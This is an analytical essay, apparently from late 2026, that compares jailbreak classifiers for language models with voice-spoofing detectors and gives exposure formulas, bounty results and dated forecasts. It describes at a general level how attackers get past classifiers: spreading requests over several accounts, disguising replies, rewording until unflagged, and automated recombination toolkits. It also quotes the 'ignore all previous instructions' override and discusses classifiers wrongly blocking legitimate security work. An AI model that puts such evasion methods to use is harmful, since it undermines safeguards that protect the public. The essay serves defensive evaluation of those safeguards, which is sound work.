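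In principle, a developer could respond to a new jailbreak much faster by generating variations on a few examples and retraining the classifier on them. Anthropic says the constitution can be adapted quickly and lists rapid updates as an option, but it did not try them in the demonstration. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how long such a fix usually takes or how well it works against the attacker's next variation.

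Small amounts of data can correct some errors, as 20 Swahili examples did for the guard that Feng and colleagues tested. But Swahili speakers were not trying to defeat the guard. Determined attackers would respond to the repair, so a fair test of rapid retraining would let them.

A repair also has to carry over to the next model. OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer worked. DeepSeek apparently did not do this successfully for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (FAR.AI, 2026) found that a public jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged, and that low-skilled attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested. The attack and the need for a repair were both public, so difficulty finding the weakness cannot explain the delay.

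### Loosening the safeguards afterwards

Since Fable 5 returned, Anthropic has spent much of its effort on reducing false alarms. In August it cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Fable 5.2 then blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*), and Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous version's.

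The classifiers may be blocking fewer requests because they have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But a developer can also reduce blocks by raising the threshold, which lets more attacks through, or by removing subjects from the forbidden list. The fall in blocked requests looks the same in each case. To identify the cause, testers would have to attack the old and new versions with the same effort and under the same rules, which Anthropic's bounties have not yet done.

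Anthropic has another way to reduce the harm from false alarms. Organisations doing beneficial cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply to use Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 without some of its safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If the people whom the classifiers most often block by mistake can get access this way, Anthropic can keep stricter thresholds for everybody else. The protection then depends partly on how well Anthropic checks the applicants.

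## How similar are voice spoofing and jailbreaking?

The record of voice spoofing and its detection is a fair guide to jailbreak classifiers where attackers and defenders face the same problem in both fields. It makes the outlook for classifiers seem worse than it is where defenders of language models have an advantage that banks lack, and better than it is where attackers have an advantage that voice spoofers lack. The table gives a judgement on each main feature.

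| Feature | What is different about jailbreaking | The speech record is |
|---|---|---|
| Training on past attacks | Very little | About right |
| Cheap public tools | Anyone can copy and reuse a working prompt | Slightly too hopeful |
| Attackers who choose the weakest point | They can also choose the weakest company | Too hopeful |
| Similar designs across defenders | Very little | About right |
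| What a successful attack contains | The harmful content has to be there | Too gloomy, except for dual-use requests |
| Access to the attacked system | The defender runs it and can read its activations | Too gloomy |
| Bans | Banks can lock accounts too | Slightly too gloomy |
| Updates | One company can change every copy | Too gloomy, if the company acts |
| Live querying | Attackers see how the defence responds | Too hopeful |
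| Blocking ordinary users | Developers usually tolerate much less of it | Too hopeful |
| Automated attacks | Better models also make better attackers | Too hopeful |
| Harm from one success | It may be catastrophic | Too hopeful about what error rate is acceptable |

### What the two contests share

Developers in both fields train their detectors on attacks they know about, and the detectors usually do worse on attacks from elsewhere. Both groups can try to get ahead of attackers by generating new examples themselves. Jailbreak developers can have a language model invent attacks, as Anthropic does, and speech developers can make fakes with any program they like, but neither group can generate examples of a method that nobody has thought of.

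Attack tools are cheap in both fields, but jailbreaks are easier to share. A fraudster needs a recording or at least a photograph of each victim, whereas a universal jailbreak works for anyone who has the text. Finding one doesn't necessarily require an expensive model. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks that were developed on small open models and then worked on frontier systems.

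Defenders can also read public jailbreaks and train on them, but they don't always do so promptly. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) reports that a one-line request to ignore all previous instructions overrode developers' instructions to OpenAI's models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. That weakness was in the models themselves, and a separate classifier should be easier to retrain, so the record of voice spoofing detection is only a slightly too optimistic guide to jailbreak classifiers in this respect.

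A more important difference is the choice of target. Berisha and colleagues point out that someone attacking a speech detector needs only one condition that the detector doesn't cover. But a thief who wants a particular customer's money still has to get past that customer's bank, whereas someone who wants help with a weapon can try every company's model and use whichever one complies.

Companies differ widely in how well they protect their models from jailbreaks. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gave a single jailbreak attempt a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A badly protected model may also be less capable, and so less useful to an attacker, but the two models that FAR.AI broke for under $300 each in July were leading ones. FAR.AI therefore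 proposes a minimum standard for all developers, made up entirely of defences that some of them already use, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

Within each field, defenders have also settled on similar designs. Berisha and colleagues reanalysed an evaluation of three spoofing detectors, all of which use wav2vec features. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic both defend against jailbreaks by screening traffic with a classifier that takes little compute and sending suspicious exchanges to one that takes more. OpenAI's first stage looks for a dangerous topic such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak.

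Jailbreak classifiers with similar designs don't necessarily have the same weaknesses, since each company trains on private data and each probe runs on a different model. In voice spoofing, attacks carried over to some detectors but not others. Speech tuned against one detector in ASVspoof 5 also defeated a related one, but detectors built on large pre-trained networks caught most of it.

### The harmful content has to survive the attack

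If voice cloning were perfect, cloned speech would have the same distribution as real speech. The classical detector would then give every recording a score of zero, and no detector could do better than guessing. Synthesis has been moving towards that limit as new programs stop leaving the traces that older ones left.

A jailbreak is different because the attacker wants the model's answer, whereas a fraudster only wants to be let in. The argument for the defender has three steps:

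1. The attack succeeds only if the attacker can recover usable harmful instructions from the reply.
2. If the model disguises its reply, it must know how to do so, and the attacker has usually explained this in the conversation.
3. A classifier that reads the whole conversation therefore has the same information as the attacker, and could in principle recover the instructions too.

In practice the classifier may not be capable enough. Anthropic's separate classifier is smaller than the model it guards, so it might miss a disguised request that the larger model can understand. The probe helps because it reads the larger model's activations. The classifier also needs access to every relevant part of the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues found that requests broken into fragments often became detectable once the model began to reassemble them. But an attacker who spreads a project over several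 conversations or accounts may never give any one classifier enough to recognise it.

The argument fails for many dual-use requests, where the same answer can serve a good or a bad purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. If a pharmacologist and a poisoner ask the same question and need the same answer, a classifier can't tell them apart from the exchange alone, just as a spoofing detector can't tell a perfect voice clone from the real speaker.

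Developers can respond by blocking the whole subject for everyone except people they have vetted, as Anthropic does through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

For openly harmful content, such as complete instructions for making a weapon, the three steps still hold, and the speech record is too pessimistic a guide. The steps don't depend on the "jailbreak tax", the loss of ability that models often show when they give disguised answers, as Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's tests. The evidence on this tax is mixed. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave cites research from ETH Zurich in which accuracy fell by up to 92% when researchers jailbroke a model trained to refuse mathematics. He also cites recent work by Daniel Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that the tax had almost disappeared in newer frontier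 models.

Gleave concludes that developers shouldn't rely on the tax, which seems right. If the tax disappears, a successful jailbreak will give the attacker a better answer, but the harmful content will still be in the conversation for a classifier to find.

The need for harmful content also affects how testers should count successes. Gleave says some tests still count a jailbreak as successful if the reply opens by agreeing to help. OpenAI now trains its models to respond helpfully while leaving out the dangerous part, so a question about building explosives may produce a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture. Counting that reply as a success would make the defence look worse than it is.

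### Other advantages for the defender

A fraudster runs voice-cloning software on a private computer, and the bank receives only the sound. But the developer of a hosted language model runs the system the attacker is trying to misuse, and can read the model's activations as it answers.

Cunningham and colleagues tested how much this helps on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get dangerous information. A probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, which was almost as good as a separate classifier made from Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, and the exchanges were fixed, so nobody could adapt to it. Attackers can't see the activations of a hosted model, but they can keep rewording a request until it is no longer flagged.

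Bans are useful only if new accounts are hard to get. Suppose an attacker has a 1.4% chance of success per attempt, the Gray Swan figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the attempts are independent. After 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 51%. If the company closes an account after five failures, each account gives the attacker a 6.8% chance, so the attacker needs ten accounts for an even chance. Anthropic says that its safeguards for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 take account of "a range of account trust signals", but it doesn't say how many accounts it closes or how soon their owners return.

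Banks can also lock an account after several failed calls, although the fraudster can then try another customer. ASVspoof scored each recording separately, so its error rates do not account for such limits. They are therefore a somewhat pessimistic guide to how well complete systems perform in both fields.

Central updates give jailbreak classifiers a clearer advantage. Users of ordinary software remain exposed until they install a fix, and publishing the fix can show attackers what was wrong. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used the open model GLM-5.3 to turn public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A company that improves a jailbreak classifier on its own servers doesn't have to publish the change or wait for customers to install it.

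Updates still don't reach every copy at once. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the new biology classifier reached Anthropic's own services on 6 August 2026 and was due to reach Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services later. That update loosened the classifier, so the delay only prolonged false alarms. A similar delay in blocking a new jailbreak would let attackers keep using it on services that hadn't yet been updated.

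The company also has to decide to act. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that companies dispute the severity of the jailbreaks FAR.AI sends them, set their own timetables for repair and don't guarantee that they will act. Retraining takes time too. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for its biology classifier, consulting experts, generating new data and testing the result. That is much faster than the ASVspoof schedule, but several commercial spoofing detectors also improved within months in 2026.

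### Advantages for the attacker

Unlike the makers of the ASVspoof attacks, someone attacking a chatbot can see each result and try again. Users of Claude Fable 5 are told when a safeguard has switched them to another model, so an attacker learns immediately that an attempt has failed. In a June 2026 announcement reproduced in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic conceded that some of these safeguards would be easier to work around once visible. It expected to accept more false alarms in return, at least for a time.

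Querying also exposes the attacker, because the company can record every failed attempt and use it as training data. Anthropic charges for some of the requests it refuses, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. As of September 2026, it charged for requests refused before any output in biology, model copying and frontier language model development, where it says false alarms are rarest. An automated attacker would have to pay for each of these failures. But Anthropic doesn't charge for such refusals in cybersecurity, where more of the people it blocks are innocent.

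The speech results are also too optimistic, because most of them allow the detector to block far more genuine users than a chatbot usually could. Fable 5 is an important exception, because Anthropic released it with almost all biology queries blocked. A less capable model answered these queries instead, so a false alarm inconvenienced users less than an outright refusal would have.

Even so, users object. In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models hamper security teams during live incidents, while their adversaries face no such restrictions. Anthropic's account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards lists incident response among the harmless activities that the classifiers should allow. When they block it anyway, the cause is usually a deliberate "safety margin", which Anthropic made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier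 models. A wider margin catches more attacks, but it also blocks more legitimate work, much of it by people defending computer networks.

Automation is likely to matter more for jailbreaking than it did for most of the history of voice spoofing. Few developers of speech synthesis were trying to beat detectors, but an attacker can have a capable language model attack a defence directly and rewrite its prompts after each failure. CyberScoop reports that researchers are already training AI attackers with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success.

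Defenders can automate too, and they have some advantages. They can query their own classifier without limit, see its scores and use their strongest unreleased models as attackers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using automated attacks to produce better training data. An outside attacker who needs an unrestricted model for this work will usually have to use an open one that is some months behind. This gives defenders a lead, but they have to find and repair as many weaknesses as possible, while an attacker needs only one.

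One successful jailbreak can also do much more harm than one successful voice spoof. A bank that halves the number of successful frauds roughly halves its losses. But suppose 100 people each try to get help with a catastrophic weapon, and each has a 10% chance of getting past the classifier. At least one is almost certain to succeed. If a better classifier halves each person's chance to 5%, the probability that at least one succeeds is still 99.4%. To bring that probability down to 1%, the classifier would have to cut each person's chance to about 0.01%.

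Most jailbreaks are far less dangerous than that, and someone who gets an answer still has to build the weapon. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks has five levels, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort a real attack would still require, and how easily others could find the technique. The history of voice spoofing detection can help estimate how often a classifier will fail, but it is of little use in deciding how many failures society can tolerate.

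### Open-weight models: no classifier to break

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, without the developer's safeguards and with no classifier to get past. Voice spoofing has no close equivalent, because a cloned voice has to get past a bank's detector whatever software produced it.

How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a public closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index of general ability. Lee and Barry (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, made a similar comparison for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also gives an average lag for overall ability. The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cyber tests for *How Far Behind the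 Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

| Comparison | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, the best from the US | 177 days |
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | The best available at the time | 4 months on average |
| Cybersecurity, 16 October 2026 (Lee and Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
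| Cybersecurity, 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

The lag measured on a given date includes the time since the open model came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November. These figures leave out the closed companies' unreleased models. Public tests may also understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

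AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. Epoch's October estimate is slightly longer, but the two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't mean the gap has widened again.

Fable 5 suggests roughly how long a classifier can keep an ability from becoming widely available. Anthropic released it on 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had a higher overall score when its weights came out 148 days later. A higher overall score doesn't prove equal skill at dangerous biology or cyber work, and a model of that size needs expensive hardware. But an attacker willing to wait for an open-weight model may not need to break the classifier.

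Open models do not necessarily refuse such work either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given.

Restricting powerful cyber models still has some value, although Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* concludes that it has become pointless. A six-month delay gives companies time to find and fix many software flaws with the stronger model before attackers have anything comparable. Such a delay is much less useful against biological weapons, since vaccines and other defences usually take longer to develop.

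Anthropic's severity scale allows for this change over time. In one of its examples, a hypothetical jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would have a severity of zero today because every scanner detects it. As open models improve, a developer can stop blocking abilities that have become freely available. The classifier then blocks only the newest abilities, each for months rather than years.

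### Would another precedent be better?

Berisha and colleagues argue that spam filters and malware detectors have an easier task than spoofing detectors. Spam has a limited set of cues in its text and structure, and developers can update filters quickly. Malware has to work within the rules of a processor and an operating system, and a defender can run a suspicious program in an isolated environment to watch what it does. These are plausible reasons to expect spam filters and malware detectors to decay more slowly, but Berisha and colleagues measured only speech detectors, so they have no decay rates for the other two to compare with the ASVspoof results.

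Malware resembles jailbreaks in the most important respect, because a malicious program has to do its damage just as a jailbreak has to produce harmful content. Williams-King and colleagues point out that malware can sometimes avoid detection by behaving harmlessly in a test environment. An attacker has less chance to do this with a jailbreak, since the classifier reads the real conversation as it happens. Malware authors can also test their programs on a private copy of an antivirus product, whereas every query to a hosted classifier passes through the company's servers.

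Spam filters can also be updated centrally, but their standard of success is too low for jailbreak classifiers. An email provider that lets through 1% of spam has done well, but a 1% success rate for weapons requests could be disastrous if attackers can keep trying.

Research on adversarial images, which are altered to make a classifier mislabel them, is a gloomier precedent. Williams-King and colleagues cite the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who thinks the field may have made its problem too difficult by giving attackers full access to the classifier's internals. The image results are therefore most relevant to open guard models, which attackers can download and study. Carlini adds that language models may be even harder to secure, so hosting a classifier privately doesn't remove all of the difficulty.

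Williams-King and colleagues prefer to compare jailbreaking with memory errors, a class of software flaw that still accounts for about 70% of reported vulnerabilities after decades of repairs. Programmers can avoid most of these errors by using languages designed to prevent them, and Williams-King and colleagues predict that attackers will keep beating language models until developers find similarly fundamental defences. As predicted, expert testers have kept finding jailbreaks. But the prediction missed how much longer this would take on the best-protected models, where the work has gone from minutes to hours without any such breakthrough.

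Jailbreak attackers and defenders probably interact most like those in malware detection. But voice spoofing is more useful for estimating how much accuracy a classifier loses on unfamiliar attacks, because speech researchers have repeatedly measured that loss in public tests.

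## What forecasts does the evidence support?

To forecast from precedent, a forecaster first gathers similar past cases, called a reference class, and counts how often the event happened. The share of cases in which it happened is the base rate. The forecaster then adjusts that rate for known differences between the past cases and the new one. Counting first helps protect the forecaster from being swayed by a persuasive story about why the new case is special.

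Suppose the question is whether the next public test of jailbreak classifiers on new attacks will include at least one attack that gives many of the leading classifiers serious trouble. In speech, all five ASVspoof editions included an attack or recording condition of that kind. Five out of five does not justify a forecast of 100%, because five cases are very few. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

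(5 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 86%

This figure should be adjusted upward because attackers can query a chatbot and try again, and downward, at least for openly harmful requests, because the harmful content has to appear in the conversation. Nobody has measured the size of either effect, so reasonable estimates could range from about 75% to 95%.

A forecast depends as much on the choice of past cases as on the arithmetic. For forecasts about expert attackers, past tests of language models are a closer match than voice spoofing. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Voice spoofing is more useful for estimating how much accuracy an unchanged classifier loses on new attacks.

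### What "keeping pace" means

A jailbreak classifier keeps pace if the attackers' position doesn't improve from one year to the next. Four measurements make that checkable.

| Measure | How to take it | The classifier keeps pace if |
|---|---|---|
| Error on unseen attacks | The share of attacks by new methods that it misses, at a fixed refusal rate | The share does not rise |
| Effort to the first universal jailbreak | The hours or money attackers spend, using the best tools of the day | The effort does not fall |
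| Repair time | Days from the first working attack to a deployed fix | It shrinks at least as fast as the time attackers need to find an attack |
| Exposed share | The share of time during which a working attack exists | The share does not rise |

The refusal rate has to stay fixed because a company can usually improve the first two figures by blocking more harmless requests. The attackers' tools have to be current because a test that reuses the same 2025 toolkit every year only measures resistance to attacks made with 2025 tools.

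The exposed share accounts for both how hard a classifier is to break and how quickly its developer repairs it, because a classifier can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it misses most new methods but its developer repairs each weakness within hours, attackers have little time to exploit it. A classifier that takes experts 100 hours to break offers little lasting protection if the weakness then stays open for a year.

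### How much of the time does a working attack exist?

The formula below is an original simplification for this comparison, not a published result. Suppose attackers take F days on average to find a working attack, and the defender then takes R days on average to repair it. After the repair, the search starts again. Each cycle has F safe days and R exposed days, so over many cycles:

exposed share = R / (F + R)

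If developers retrain a spoofing detector only when a new ASVspoof dataset appears, about every 24 months, and a new speech synthesiser gets past it every month, the detector is exposed for 24 / (1 + 24), or 96%, of the time. But many new synthesisers don't get past existing detectors. If only one in ten does, the average time between successful ones (F) rises to 10 months and the exposed share falls to 71%. If the vendor also repairs the detector within a month each time, the share falls to 9%.

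For jailbreaks, the best public figures come from the test of Anthropic's production classifiers, in which Cunningham and colleagues recorded one high-risk vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours. If attackers together spend 1,000 hours a week, equivalent to 25 people working full time, then F, the time they need to find a vulnerability, is about 12 days. A working attack would exist about 20% of the time if repairs take three days, and about 8% if they take one.

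The figure of 1,000 hours is a guess. Participants in Anthropic's public demonstration of February 2025 worked about 3,700 hours in a week. At that rate, F would be just over three days, and a three-day repair would leave the system exposed 48% of the time.

With only one vulnerability found, the 95% Poisson interval for the discovery rate runs from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours. At 1,000 hours a week, F could be anywhere from 2 to 480 days, and with a three-day repair, the exposed share could be anywhere from 58% to less than 1%. The 20% illustrates how the quantities are related and is not a measurement of Anthropic's system.

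The clean result on universal jailbreaks is similarly weak. If one takes H hours to find on average, the chance of finding none in 1,736 hours is:

P(none) = e^(−1,736 / H)

If attackers needed an average of about 580 hours to find a universal jailbreak, the test would have had a 5% chance of finding none. The test therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate as high as one per 580 hours. At that rate, attackers working 1,000 hours a week would find a new one about four days after each repair. If each repair took three days, the system would be exposed 43% of the time. The result is also compatible with no universal jailbreak existing.

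### Faster attackers and hidden attacks

The exposed share depends only on the ratio of R to F. If automation makes attackers ten times faster, the developer has to make repairs ten times faster to keep that share the same.

A developer can't start a repair before learning of the attack, so if the attack stays hidden for D days, the exposed period becomes D + R. In the table, F is 12 days unless attackers speed up. The last column drops the assumption that attackers stop searching once they have a working attack. If they continue, and each attack needs its own repair, the exposed share is 1 − e^(−R/F), where R includes any hidden days.

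| Situation | Exposed share, one attack at a time | Exposed share, overlapping attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One-day repair | 8% | 8% |
| Three-day repair | 20% | 22% |
| Nineteen-day repair, as for Claude Fable 5, but with the model left online | 61% | 79% |
| Attackers ten times faster, three-day repair | 71% | 92% |
| Attackers ten times faster, seven-hour repair | 20% | 22% |
| Attack hidden for 30 days, then a three-day repair | 73% | 93% |

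Keeping an attack secret for a month does about as much damage as a tenfold increase in attack speed. Faster retraining doesn't shorten the time an attack stays hidden, so a developer that retrains quickly also needs a way to find the attacks it has missed.

It is difficult to notice when a classifier stops working, because it gives no error message. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that raises an alarm when the distribution of a classifier's scores changes. It detected 87% of the changes, on average about 40 prompts after they began. But the changes were abrupt, mostly from harmless prompts to harmful ones. Someone who sends a few disguised requests among millions of ordinary ones would barely move the distribution. Without recalibration, the monitor also gave 5.4 times as many false alarms on more varied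 traffic.

Leong had more success comparing the scores of two classifiers. The second classifier, which the attack had not targeted, flagged 37 of the 49 prompts tuned to get past the first. When the attacker tuned prompts against both at once, with full access to their internals, 11 of 20 scored below the threshold on both. A second classifier is therefore useful for detecting attacks as long as attackers don't know about it or can't test against it.

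Developers also learn about attacks from outsiders, if outsiders have a way to report them. Gleave reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier model developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. These changes should shorten R, but only for attacks that people report.

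Defenders can automate the search as well. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a talk at the secwest security conference, describes a guard model under continuous attack by AI agents. The guard is trained on the agents' verified successes and on harmless prompts it wrongly blocked. A new version is deployed only if it still catches enough attacks and keeps false positives within a set limit. The agents produced so many findings that, according to the speakers, sorting the false positives became a problem in itself.

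An automated search takes money rather than attacker-hours, so F can also come from a price. FAR.AI's toolkit recombined known jailbreak techniques and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

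An attacker who spends $1,000 a day would therefore break Grok 4.5 in about an hour and a half, but would need at least two weeks to break either of the others. If each repair takes three days, Grok 4.5 would be exposed 98% of the time and each of the others at most 18%. The 18% figure is too low if attackers adapt. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, since the toolkit did not revise an attack after it was refused.

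### Assumptions behind the formula

The formula assumes that attackers find weaknesses at a constant rate. They probably find the easiest ones first, so a classifier that stays in service should become harder to break as its developer repairs it. But a new model or a retrained classifier can introduce new weaknesses. Researchers jailbroke Fable 5 within three days of its release, which fits the idea that the risk is highest just after a launch.

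The assumption that all attackers are equally skilled is worse. The one participant who broke Anthropic's production classifiers reported 30 hours of work. Five people who could do the same, each working 40 hours a week, would find a break about once a day. If each break took three days to repair, the system would be exposed 74% of the time. One success can't establish that several such people exist, but the average for a crowd is clearly a poor guide to how quickly a small expert team would find breaks.

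The basic formula also assumes that only one attack works at a time. This makes little difference when repairs are much faster than discoveries, but when repairs are slower, the formula substantially underestimates exposure, as the last column of the table shows.

Average exposure time doesn't account for severity. In the Fable 5 jailbreak, Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic classed the jailbreak as minor because it found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was judging its own product, but its judgement is specific enough for others to check. A day of exposure to an attack like this is far less serious than a day of exposure to a universal jailbreak for biological weapons,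 so the two should not be averaged together.

### Seven forecasts

These forecasts date from 5 December 2026. The first two cover open guard models that stay fixed after release. The next three cover production systems facing crowds or low-effort attackers, and the last two cover production systems facing well-resourced experts.

| Forecast | Deadline | Probability | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
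| The median open guard released before 2027 catches less than 70% of jailbreaks written after its release | End of 2027 | 80% | The first independent comparison published in 2027 with at least five guards and 300 such jailbreaks, where the guards block at most 5% of harmless prompts |
| A tuned attack gets more than half of its harmful prompts past each of three open guards released in 2027 | End of 2028 | 90% | A published paper that tests the guards at their default thresholds |
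| A bounty of 1,000 to 2,000 hours on chemical or biological weapons finds no universal jailbreak | End of 2027 | 70% | The first such result that Anthropic or OpenAI publishes in 2027 |
| A leading developer publishes the report date and repair date of at least five jailbreaks | End of 2027 | 30% | A public record from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI |
| At least one leading closed model released in 2028 still breaks for under $1,000 | End of 2028 | 75% | FAR.AI's leaderboard, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or the developer of Grok |
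| Experts find a universal jailbreak for a system that Anthropic or OpenAI released in 2027 | End of 2027 | 90% | A report by a government institute or an independent testing organisation |
| A first universal jailbreak for biological misuse takes experts more than 70 hours | End of 2028 | 40% | A report by the same kinds of testers that gives the hours of human work |

If nobody publishes a suitable test, the forecasts that depend on a comparison of guards, a bounty or the leaderboard count as neither right nor wrong. The other forecasts count as wrong if no qualifying report appears by the deadline.

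Open guards have the weakest record on new attacks. In Young's tests, every guard with a usable estimate caught fewer than half of the new harmful prompts. Feng and colleagues trained a guard without any jailbreaks, and it caught fewer than half of the jailbreaks they tested it on. The probability is 80% rather than higher because future guards may be built on much better language models, and because the "new" jailbreaks in a comparison may turn out to be old methods in new words.

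It is safer to forecast that a tuned attack will succeed, because an attacker who downloads a guard can test any number of prompts in private without losing an account. Routine tests can make such a guard look stronger than it is. In Leong's tests, jailbreak templates got past fine-tuned classifiers only 1% of the time, and a limited attack that rewrote its prompts after each failure succeeded 3.3% of the time. The attacks that worked used the classifier's own gradients, which show how each change to a prompt would alter the score. The forecast is most likely to fail because nobody tests three guards from the right year.

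The bounty forecast starts from two clean results, 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production classifiers and about 1,000 hours on Fable 5. If every rate of discovery was equally likely beforehand, the chance of finding nothing in another h hours, after H hours without a success, is:

P(none again) = H / (H + h)

Setting H to 2,736 and h to 1,500 gives 65%. Better attack tools should lower that figure, while better classifiers and a company's freedom to choose which results it publishes should raise it. A final figure of 70% assumes that the upward adjustments are slightly larger. The two bounties covered different subjects and systems, so their combined hours are only a rough guide.

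Published repair dates would be the most useful new evidence, because nobody outside a company can calculate its exposed share without them. This is also why none of the seven forecasts is about the exposed share. A common way of grading jailbreaks would make repair records easier to compare. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed one modelled on the severity scores security teams already use for software flaws.

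Companies still have reasons not to disclose how long their systems stayed vulnerable, but governments may learn more than the public does. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the US Commerce Secretary reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic has agreed to notify the government of malicious activity involving its models.

The forecast about easy jailbreaks depends on differences between companies, which a general improvement in technique won't remove. FAR.AI says defences already exist for every weakness it found, so a developer that lags behind could catch up by 2028 if it chose to. But the differences persisted through 2026. In Gray Swan's November tests, single attempts to get help with biological weapons from Gemini 4 Neon succeeded 6.2% of the time, more than four times the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons.

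The base rate of success for expert attackers is close to 100%. Experts even broke Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, in which bounty participants had found no universal jailbreak. The remaining 10% covers the chance that a system holds for a year, or that testers find a jailbreak but agree not to announce it.

A forecast that experts will need more than 70 hours to jailbreak a model is much less certain. That is ten times as long as the AI Security Institute needed for the better-protected of two models in 2025. The Institute broke the weaker model using a publicly known vulnerability but needed a new universal jailbreak for the stronger one, so part of the improvement was a one-time gain from blocking attacks that were already public. AI agents may also take over most of the search for jailbreaks, in which case human hours could fall even as the system gets harder to break.

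After the deadlines, anyone can score the forecasts by squaring the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), then averaging the results. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25, so a higher average would mean the method had added nothing.

### How other forecasts compare

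Few published forecasts address jailbreak defences directly, and the ones on prediction markets are small. In one market, based on a question from Nicholas Carlini, traders bet on when there will be a state-of-the-art, open-weight AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking and prompt injection. The system must have been out for a while with no research papers showing how to break it, and be about as dependable against ordinary attacks as Linux or the Chrome browser, though it doesn't have to be perfect.

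An undated snapshot of the market shows a 51% chance by January 2027, 57% by January 2028 and 76% by January 2029. It still shows a 22% chance for January 2026, so the prices may well be a year old or more. The market uses play money, and people have bet very little of it.

Those probabilities look far too high. The AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, and that the developer can't patch copies people have already downloaded. A model that met the January 2027 deadline would also have to be in use already. A probability below 5% for January 2028 would fit the evidence better. The institute mentions one promising approach, leaving certain harmful material out of the training data so the model never learns it, but considers its effectiveness unclear.

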